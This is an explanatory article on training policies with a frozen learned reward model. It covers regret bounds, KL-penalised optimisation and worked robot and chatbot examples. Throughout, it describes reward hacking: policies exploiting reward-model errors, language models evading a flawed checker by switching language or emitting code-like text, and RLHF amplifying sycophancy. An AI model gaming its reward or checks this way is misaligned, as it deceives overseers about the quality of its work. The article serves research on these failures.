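# Training a policy on rewards predicted by a frozen reward model

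## How a policy is trained on predicted rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots that handle objects, and the language models behind chatbots. The reward is easy to get in a video game because the game keeps score, but most other tasks have no score. For example, a kitchen has no sensor that registers whether a robot has cleared the table properly, and there is no formula for calculating how helpful a chatbot's answer was.

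A common remedy is to learn the reward too. Developers collect examples of behaviour with some judgement of each, and fit a reward model that predicts the reward for behaviour nobody has judged. The policy, the trained system that chooses actions or writes responses, then learns from those predictions. The reward model is frozen if developers stop changing it before policy training begins. Its mistakes then go uncorrected, and training pushes the policy toward behaviour that scores well, even when the score is wrong. The predicted reward can then rise while the true reward, meaning what the designers want maximised, stalls or falls. Researchers call behaviour with that effect reward hacking or reward exploitation.

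### States, actions and return

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf. The state of the scene includes where the arm, cup and shelf are, and whether the gripper is closed. The robot usually has no direct access to the state and works from an observation, such as a camera image. It then takes an action, such as a small movement of one joint, and the scene enters a new state. The policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action given the current observation. A transition is one such step, made up of the observation, the action and the next observation. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded attempt from start to finish.

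The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in a rollout with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, success at step 10 gives a return of about 0.90 and success at step 50 gives about 0.61, so the quicker attempt is rated higher. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return over many rollouts.

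The same scheme applies to language models in a simplified form. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the prompt as the state and the model's whole response as the action. The response gets a single reward, usually without discounting, and the attempt ends.

### Three ways to train a reward model

A reward model is normally a neural network that takes an observation, a video or a text and returns a number r̂, the predicted reward. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) call this kind of function a "reward decoder" in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. Methods for training a reward model differ mainly in the labels available to developers.

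The simplest case is regression on rewards observed earlier. In a simulator the position of every object is known, so the program can compute a reward at each step. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, record observations, actions and rewards there and train a network to minimise the squared error

loss = (r̂ − r)²

averaged over the recorded steps. A prediction of 0.7 where the reward was 1 costs 0.09. Regression needs a target number for every step, but the number need not be a reward that anyone observed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use elapsed time in videos of successful demonstrations: frame t of a video with T frames has the target t/T, and a video that does not match the written instruction has the target zero throughout. This gives a reward at every step for almost no labelling work. It also assumes that progress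 is steady, so a demonstrator who hesitates over the cup for two seconds still earns rising targets.

Often nobody can supply a sensible number, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and found that, in some domains, comparing was easier for them than scoring. To turn comparisons into rewards, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. Then

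P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person prefers A and 1.31 if they prefer B, and training adjusts the two scores to reduce the loss. For a language model, R is the score of a whole response. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

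The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of rewards, so in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by experiment.

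The remaining kind of label is success or failure. A person, or a program that can check the answer, marks each attempt y = 1 or y = 0, and the reward model outputs a probability of success p. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A prediction of p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Developers must also choose how to turn p into a reward. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier of camera images for each of four robotic assembly tasks, and sets the reward to 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead defines the reward at each step as the probability of eventual success given everything so far, so one label at the end of an attempt is enough to provide a signal throughout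 it. *FLORA* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with five grades from complete failure to complete success, and rescales the expected grade to a number between 0 and 1.

Lambert describes the equivalent for mathematical reasoning, the outcome reward model, which is trained with a cross-entropy loss at every token (a word or piece of a word) of a solution. The label for each token is whether the final answer was right, so a faulty step is labeled correct if the solution happens to end correctly. These labels take little work to produce because nobody has to read the steps.

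### The training loop

With the reward model finished, policy training is a short cycle. Wang and colleagues, who use it to adapt policies to surroundings that look different from those in training, give it in roughly this form:

1. Freeze the reward model.
2. Run the current policy and record each observation o, action a and next observation o′.
3. Compute the predicted reward r̂ for each transition.
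4. Store (o, a, r̂, o′) in a replay buffer, a memory from which the algorithm draws its training examples.
5. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, treating r̂ as the reward.
6. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

Algorithms differ in how they carry out step 5. One large group estimates Q(o, a), the return to expect after taking action a on observation o. In its basic version, each stored transition supplies a target for that estimate:

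target = r̂ + γ · (highest Q available at o′)

Repeating this over many transitions passes a high predicted reward back to the steps that led to it. If the reward model gives a high score to a closed gripper near the cup, the approach to the cup gains value as well. Policy-gradient algorithms, the usual choice for language models, directly raise the probability of actions that led to a higher predicted return than expected and lower the probability of the rest. In both cases, the arithmetic is the same as with a real reward.

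The policy generates its own training data, so the data change as it improves. A robot that at first only waves its arm near a cup will later grasp it, drop it and perhaps wedge it against a shelf, and the frozen reward model has to score all of these behaviors. The reward model's coverage is how well its training data represent the situations that the policy will reach.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns the true reward at step 2, and the update at step 5 uses it. Here, r̂ replaces the true reward in both steps. Developers also normally watch a curve of true return to see whether training is working, when to stop, and which saved version of the policy to keep. Without observed rewards, the only curve they have without extra measurement is the curve of predicted return.

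A reward model can also affect training by determining when an attempt ends. In the automatic training runs of *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, an attempt stops as a success once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, so an error in the model can cut the attempt short. Zhang and colleagues instead had a person signal success, and their algorithm adds a bonus each time the person does so. They used a person because someone had to be there to reset the scene anyway, and because reward ranges varied across new tasks, so a fixed threshold on the learned reward did not carry over. Their policy therefore still receives a small amount of true reward in each successful attempt, and their results are evidence about a slightly easier problem than training on predicted rewards alone.

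In experiments, researchers often know the true reward but hide it from the system. Ibarz and colleagues covered the on-screen score in each Atari game so that the system could not read it, and afterwards used the score to grade the policy.

Many training runs add a restraint to step 5. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, the policy as it was before training on predicted rewards: it is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses y that the trained policy produces, where π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two behave identically and grows when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the predicted reward,

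r̂ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. According to Lambert, most implementations for language models used such a penalty as of 2026. The reason that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give in their survey of the field is that a policy free to drift may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model.

### Two neighbouring arrangements

Much of the research on learned rewards keeps updating the reward model during policy training instead of freezing it. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy produces rollouts and learns from predicted rewards while people compare clips from those rollouts and the reward model is refit to all the comparisons collected so far. Ibarz and colleagues alternate these activities, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during training on their fullest schedule. *Cooper* (2025) extends joint updating to language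 models. Training thus keeps receiving human feedback on the behaviour the policy has just learned. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expect this to let the reward model adapt to the states the policy is now visiting, and to let users spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model.

Ibarz and colleagues update their reward model during training, so a saved reward would go out of date. They therefore store transitions without rewards and compute each reward when the algorithm needs it. A frozen model always predicts the same reward for the same input, so r̂ can be saved and reused.

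The other arrangement keeps the reward model fixed and collects no new experience. *Beyond Reward* (2023) starts from a fixed collection of old rollouts and human preferences between some of them. Earlier methods in this setting learn a reward function from the preferences, use it to label every stored transition, and train a policy on the labelled data with an offline algorithm, which learns without acting. Shin (2023) recommends this approach in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* for cases where trials on real hardware are expensive or unsafe and no accurate simulator exists. It can also require less computing. *OGPO* (2026) reports about 68 hours on four consumer graphics cards for four suites of simulated robot tasks, compared with about 175 hours on eight data-centre processors for a single suite with online training.

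Errors in the reward model matter in both cases, but the policy has different opportunities to encounter them. An old dataset is fixed, so developers could in principle check every label before training starts. A policy that collects fresh experience can reach a situation that appears in no dataset, receive a mistakenly high reward there, and return to it thousands of times. It can also discover better ways of doing the task than any in the old recordings. Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches, using one reward model first to label stored demonstrations for offline training and then to score fresh attempts at a new task.

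### Reasons for freezing the model

Developers sometimes have to use a frozen reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards for robots often depend on quantities, such as exact object positions, that are available only in the simulator. Once the robot is in the real world, developers have no rewards to retrain the model on, so they can either keep it frozen or stop reward-based learning.

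Researchers most often learn a reward model to reduce the cost of human feedback, but most of that saving doesn't depend on freezing the model. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their reward model needed human feedback on less than 1% of the interactions even though it kept learning, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time. Freezing saves only the remaining expense and the trouble of keeping raters available while the policy trains. That expense is larger on physical robots because, as *FLORA* notes, a person labels each episode, whereas a simulator reports success automatically.

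A frozen model also gives the policy a stable target. If the reward model changes during training, the algorithm's existing estimates of return become outdated. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because these cope better with a changing reward, and they had to adjust the exploration setting for one of them. Stability is helpful but not essential, since Ibarz and colleagues later trained a Q-based algorithm successfully on a reward model that kept changing.

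Finally, a frozen model makes runs easier to repeat and compare. Under joint training, the reward depends on which clips the raters saw, when they saw them, and how they answered, so two runs end up with different rewards. A frozen model is a single file that developers can test before any policy trains on it. They can also use it to compare two algorithms on the same reward, or train a new policy on it from scratch and measure the true reward that policy earns. Ibarz and colleagues trained new policies this way with their most successful reward models, a procedure known as a relearning test.

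## How an error in the reward model changes what the policy learns

A frozen reward model's errors don't change during policy training, but the damage from each error depends on how often the policy reaches the situation where it occurs. The policy's own actions largely determine how often that happens.

### From errors in reward to errors in return

Let R(s, a) be the true reward for taking action a in state s, and R̂(s, a) the predicted reward. The error e(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) is positive where the model overrates a step. For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true return and Ĵ(π) the average predicted return. Both add up discounted rewards along the same rollouts, so the gap between them adds up discounted errors:

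Ĵ(π) − J(π) = average of (e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …)

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ). Dividing them by that sum turns them into shares, so let d(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Then

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) · e(s, a)

The predicted return exceeds the true return by the average reward error over the steps the policy visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. For a chatbot response that earns a single reward, the multiplier is 1 because there are no later steps.

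In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They say such rewards are rare because return is a weighted sum of the shares of time the policy spends on each activity, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions weight activities differently, the policy can usually shift time between activities in a way that raises one return and lowers the other.

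A guarantee is still possible if the error is small everywhere. Suppose it never exceeds ε in either direction. An average of errors then cannot exceed ε either, so predicted and true return differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) for every policy. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest predicted return. The regret of π̂ is the true return lost by using it instead of π*:

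J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher predicted return than π̂. So

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose two activities can go on forever, with true rewards of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε per step, and the model predicts 0.5 for both. A policy can then settle on the worse one and lose 2ε at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. That is small when the best policy has a return near 100, but it is useless for the robot that earns 0.90 by putting a cup on a shelf at step 10, because the bound is larger than the robot's return.

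### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers cannot measure the error everywhere. They measure its average size over a dataset, in which each step (s, a) appears with some frequency D(s, a). To carry that average over to a policy, let C(π) be the largest value of d(s, a)/D(s, a), the factor by which the policy visits some step more often than the dataset does. If the average size of the error on the data is ε, its average over the policy's visits is at most C(π) · ε, and the regret bound becomes

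regret ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε/(1 − γ)

Coverage is good when C(π*) and C(π̂) are both small. Developers may be able to keep C(π*) small by including skilled demonstrations, but they cannot know C(π̂) in advance because π̂ depends on the reward model's errors.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 steps includes one in which the gripper presses the cup against the side of the shelf. The true reward there is 0 and the model predicts 1, while every other prediction is correct. The average error is only 0.0001, so the model would appear very accurate in testing. But a policy that stays in that position indefinitely collects a predicted reward of 1 at each step, which at γ = 0.99 gives a predicted return of 100, against a true return of 0. If it takes 10 steps to get there, the predicted return is still about 90, a hundred times what the policy would earn by putting the cup on the shelf in the same time.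 Even if the model overrated the position by only 0.02, staying there would have a higher predicted return than putting the cup on the shelf, at 1.8 against 0.90.

People can introduce this type of error when they approve of a step because it usually leads to success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a simple example in which a slight confusion of means with ends is enough for optimisation to produce severely misaligned behaviour. A closed gripper near the cup should earn no reward of its own. If the reward model gives it one, the robot receives that reward again at every step it waits.

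Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study which data distributions guarantee that a reward model with low error leads to a policy with low regret. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error as a fraction of the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution safe, for a given ε and L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. A single reward model that meets this error limit but leads to a policy with regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

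Their first theorem is encouraging. If the data give every state and action some positive probability, there is always an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. The size of that ε is the difficulty. They prove safety when

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest D(s, a)) · L

and show that this limit is tight up to a factor of √2. Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a task whose worst and best policies have returns of 0 and 100. The first two factors then reduce to 1/√2. If the rarest step makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the average error must stay below about 0.000007. A task with a million possible steps has at least one with a frequency of one in a million or less, which lowers the limit at least another hundredfold.

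For a fixed ε, many data distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and visits only steps that together make up less than ε of the data. Their proof constructs a reward model that gives those steps the highest possible reward and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error stays below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit separate sets of steps, no data distribution is safe, because none can cover all of those sets well. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think chatbots may come close to this condition, since a harmful answer can appear in many languages and styles. Their example is harmful text in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

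They also derive an exact test for training without a penalty. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires knowing the true reward and the environment's dynamics, so the test works only in toy problems.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy does not remove the problem in the worst case. Fluri and colleagues prove that the trained policy beats the reference policy if the predicted rewards are sufficiently accurate and the data cover everything. But the data distribution is still unsafe if it contains too little of what a worst-case policy does, and how much is too little depends on the penalty. They also prove that the data can be unsafe in the usual language-model procedure, where people compare responses written by the reference policy and a KL penalty keeps the trained policy close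 to the reference policy. This result applies whenever each prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. That condition is easy to meet because a language model gives almost every possible response a tiny probability.

These theorems concern what accuracy can guarantee, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how much they explain failures in practice. Other theoretical work suggests less damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare two policies with the same starting point, one trained on the true reward and the other on a reward that is wrong only for some improbable responses. They prove that the two policies stay close for a given training time if the initial probability of those responses is low enough, because the algorithm only weakly reinforces responses that the policy rarely produces. The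 proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so rare errors are less dangerous in a short run than in a long one. Fluri and colleagues instead assume that training reaches the optimum, however long that takes.

### Errors that do not matter, and errors that do

Some differences between predicted and true reward never change which policy is best. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, so the policies keep the same ranking. Scale does matter if training includes a KL penalty, because doubling the rewards then has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β.

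Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless if all attempts have the same length, because it adds the same amount, c(1 + γ + γ² + …), to every policy's return. It can do harm when the policy can prolong or end an attempt. The cup robot gets 1 for success, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. If c is added to each step, finishing now gives a return of 1 + c, while carrying on forever gives c/(1 − γ), or 100c with γ = 0.99. Once c exceeds 1/99, about 0.01, the best policy never puts the cup on the shelf. A negative constant favors ending the attempt early. If success is 10 steps away and the constant is below about −0.1, a robot that can end the attempt at once by knocking the cup off the table gets a higher return by doing so.

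Preference data don't determine this constant. Setting it by a convention, such as giving the rewards a mean of zero, doesn't change how well the model fits people's choices, but it can determine whether the policy finishes its task.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, observed both effects in small grid worlds. In the method they study, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert, and the policy earns more for steps that look expert. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive. Another, log D, is always negative. To analyse the positive version, they assume a perfect classifier that pays r for each expert action and 0 for any other. A policy can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate wrong and right actions instead of finishing. If the expert's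 path has p steps, the final one is worth γᵖ⁻¹r and the loop is worth

γᵖr + γᵖ⁺²r + γᵖ⁺⁴r + … = γᵖr/(1 − γ²)

Looping yields at least as much discounted reward as the final step if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, looping yields almost 50 times as much.

In experiments by Jena and colleagues, policies trained on positive rewards failed to complete the tasks. Negative rewards worked in simple environments where only reaching the goal ended an episode, even when the researchers fixed the classifier's output D at 0.5, which made the reward the same for every step and left it with no information about the task. In environments with other ways to end an episode, such as touching lava or opening the wrong door, negative rewards led to worse policies. The researchers update their classifier during training, but their derivation uses a fixed reward, and the run with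 D = 0.5 amounts to training on a frozen one. That run also shows that a worthless reward model can appear to work if the task is to finish quickly. Their remedy is a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D), with which the policy never gains by looping in the same idealised setting. Giving every episode the same length also removes the effect of adding a constant to the reward.

Random errors that are independent of behaviour do little damage as well. Suppose each score contains a fresh error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average over 10,000 similar attempts then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so training still favours the better behaviour. For rewards of 0 or 1, let FP be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and FN the chance that it rejects a right one. If these chances are the same for all wrong answers and for all right ones,

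average observed reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true reward

If the reward model rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. Right answers still score higher on average, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models, reports that learning slows in proportion as the gap shrinks, stops when the gap is zero and reverses when it is negative.

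The evidence partly agrees with the formula. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 5 percentage points. The formula describes average updates, while real runs have a limited number of steps and other settings that noise can disturb.

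A frozen reward model returns the same wrong number for the same input however often the policy revisits it, so the policy cannot average the error away as it could with a noisy sensor that gives a new reading each time. In a theoretical paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish raters' independent mistakes, which tend to cancel as the dataset grows, from a persistent shift in judgement, for instance under stressful working conditions, which survives aggregation. Any labelling error that has not cancelled out when developers freeze the model becomes a fixed error for the policy, even if it began as pure chance.

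Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested whether a policy can learn to produce the inputs that the model misjudges. They built errors into an exact checker for decimal arithmetic, and chose the difficulty so that training with a correct checker raised the share of right answers from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting right answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only delayed progress, because one model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

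Wrongly accepted answers had worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and learning stalled because the rewards no longer differed. When it accepted everything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at about 64%. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number.

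To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues compare the true reward of outputs that have a given feature with the average over all outputs. A common feature that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, and one that goes with right answers leads to a plateau. Rare features that go with wrong answers fade away, as the result of Shang and colleagues would suggest. Rare features that go with right answers can still spread, because training reinforces them along with the correct reasoning, and the policy then earns the reward whether or not the reasoning is correct. A low initial error rate therefore doesn't guarantee good final accuracy. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the truth, the initial error rate fell but the final accuracy was worse.

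### How training selects overestimates

A reward model can be right on average and still overestimate the behaviour that training selects. Suppose several behaviours have equal true value, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring behaviour has an expected error of about +1.5 among 10 behaviours, +2.5 among 100 and +3.2 among 1,000. Choosing the highest score creates this upward bias because it favours behaviours that the model has overestimated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

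Selecting the highest-scoring behaviour can still help when true values differ. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, about half of the selected behaviour's advantage in score is real, and a stronger search keeps finding better behaviour. If the errors have heavier tails than the true values, the outcome is worse because the very highest scores are mostly due to error.

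Khalaf and colleagues study the simplest form of selection, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. As n grows, the average true reward of the chosen response may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point, but this holds only under a further condition on how true reward varies with the reward model's score. If true reward falls, rises and falls again as the score increases, its average can do the same as n grows. A first decline or a later recovery in true reward therefore does not establish whether further optimisation would help or harm.

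Reinforcement learning also selects for actions that lead to overrated states later, because updates to Q pass overestimates back to earlier steps just as they pass back deserved rewards. If a policy can stay in an overrated position for a predicted return of 100, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the step before it gets a value of 99, the tenth step before it about 90, and the hundredth about 37. States that the reward model scores accurately thus get inflated values because they lead to a state that it overrates. A few accidental visits to the overrated position can be enough to start this.

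Underestimates have a milder effect. A policy that meets an undeserved low score moves elsewhere, and the loss is serious only if the underrated behaviour was among the best available. Shang and colleagues make this precise for policy gradients. In their simplest case, the quantity that sets a response's probability grows at a rate of

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average predicted reward)

so an error matters little if the score stays below the initial average, except where the response was in fact the best one. The first factor also gives common responses a head start. A mediocre response with a probability of 0.5 and a score 0.1 above the average gets a push of 0.05. An excellent one with a probability of 0.01 and a score 0.5 above it gets 0.005. Shang and colleagues prove that training can linger around mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time, and that wrongly giving them a low score can therefore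 speed up learning. The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even though they produce no exploitation: overrating a poor response that is common can slow the policy down on its way to a good one.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where training leads if it runs to completion. Let y be a whole response or rollout. The policy maximises

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

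Define another policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r̂(y) in the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the optimum. Researchers call it an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with strength 1/β. When 1/β is zero, π_β equals the reference policy, and as 1/β grows, π_β concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. The formula is an approximation for rollouts in an environment with chance events, because the policy can reweight its own actions but not the chance events.

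The formula shows how much the penalty protects against rare errors. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times and all its other responses have the same score. The formula gives the rare response a probability of one half when its score is higher than the others by β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β = 0.1, the required lead is 1.38, which is impossible for a reward model that outputs a probability of success, since its scores lie between 0 and 1. A model trained on comparisons has no such limit, and this is how the worst cases of Fluri and colleagues get past the penalty. Moving all probability to a more common failure, one that the reference policy produces 10% of the time, requires a KL divergence of only 2.3, compared with 13.8 for the one-in-a-million response.

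For weak optimisation there is a simple rule. When r̂/β is small, exp(r̂/β) is approximately 1 + r̂/β. Consider a class of outcomes with an initial probability p and an average score m, where the average over all outcomes is M. Then

new probability ≈ p · (1 + m/β)/(1 + M/β) ≈ p · (1 + (m − M)/β)

The class becomes more frequent if its average score exceeds the overall average. It need not outscore the successes.

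Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this rule to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. At any strength, the change in a behaviour's frequency depends on the behaviour's covariance with exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, so the change is near zero if the reference policy almost always or almost never behaves that way. The direction of the change can reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can then increase agreement even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

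### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose a robot's attempts end in one of three ways. It succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the reward model scores these at 0.6. In 10% it fails in a way that looks like success, for example by putting the wrong cup on the shelf, and these attempts score 0.7. In the other 70% it plainly fails and scores 0.2. The average score is 0.33. The tilt formula then gives these frequencies:

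| Strength 1/β | Success | Plausible failure | Plain failure | Mean predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 31.4% | 19.2% | 49.4% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 43.5% | 35.9% | 20.6% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 41.3% | 56.1% | 2.6% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 0.68 |

Predicted reward rises with each row of the table. The success rate more than doubles, to about 44%, and then falls almost to where it began. Increasing the strength makes an outcome more likely if its score exceeds the current mean predicted reward. The success rate therefore peaks at 45%, when the mean predicted reward reaches 0.6 at a strength of about 6.7.

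*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two regimes of this kind. In the first, plain failures are common and score badly, so successes and plausible failures both replace them. As optimisation strength rises to 5, the success rate improves steadily, but plausible failures also grow from 10% to 36%, which someone tracking only the success rate would miss. In the second regime, few plain failures remain, so plausible failures grow mainly at the expense of successes. The ratio of plausible failures to successes is 0.5 · exp(0.1/β), so a score lead of only 0.1 is enough to make plausible failures the more common outcome if optimisation is strong enough. At a strength of 20, there are almost four plausible failures for each success.

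In the first regime, plausible failures can become more common even if the reward model scores them below successes. If they scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, they would still grow from 10% to 17% at a strength of 5, because 0.5 is well above the initial average of 0.31. Under stronger optimisation, the lower score would let successes dominate, and plausible failures would eventually disappear. Stronger optimisation can thus reduce one failure and increase another, depending on which outcomes score highest.

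The calculation assumes that the policy can exchange any outcome for any other. Luo and colleagues note that if it can exchange a failure only for certain outcomes, the average should cover only those outcomes. They also treat the formula as a first approximation for training a whole network, since training creates behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Within those limits, they used the formula to make predictions from the initial policy's attempts alone, and tested those predictions on robot tasks.

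The example also shows why a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's behaviour poorly predicts the result of training. A test set drawn from the reference policy consists of 70% plain failures. At a strength of 20, the trained policy almost never produces plain failures, and plausible failures are almost eight times as common as in the test set. A reward model could score plain failures perfectly and do well on the test, yet be wrong about nearly everything the trained policy does. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a distribution shift that the policy induces, since the learned reward determines the data on which its errors will matter.

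One analysis uses a simplified setting in which the reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. It fits the reward model with more weight on high-reward examples, as the tilt will later give them, and bounds how much true reward the resulting policy loses. A lower β concentrates the policy on better behaviour but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of β is acceptable. That range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect frozen model instead of the observed rewards.

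## Choosing the data and labels for the reward model

A frozen reward model does not learn from the behaviour that the policy discovers, so most of its errors come from developers' earlier choices about which behaviour to record, how to label it, and how much of each attempt to include in the model's input. More data of the same kind reduces random errors but does not correct the errors caused by those choices.

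### Balancing good and bad behaviour

When a reward model keeps learning alongside a policy, new comparisons can correct the errors that the policy starts to exploit. Good results for that policy therefore don't show that the finished reward model could train a new policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) checks this with relearning tests. It calls the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, and the new policy trained on the frozen model the relearner. The relearner starts from random parameters, so early in training it behaves in clumsy ways that the sampler stopped showing long before the reward model was frozen.

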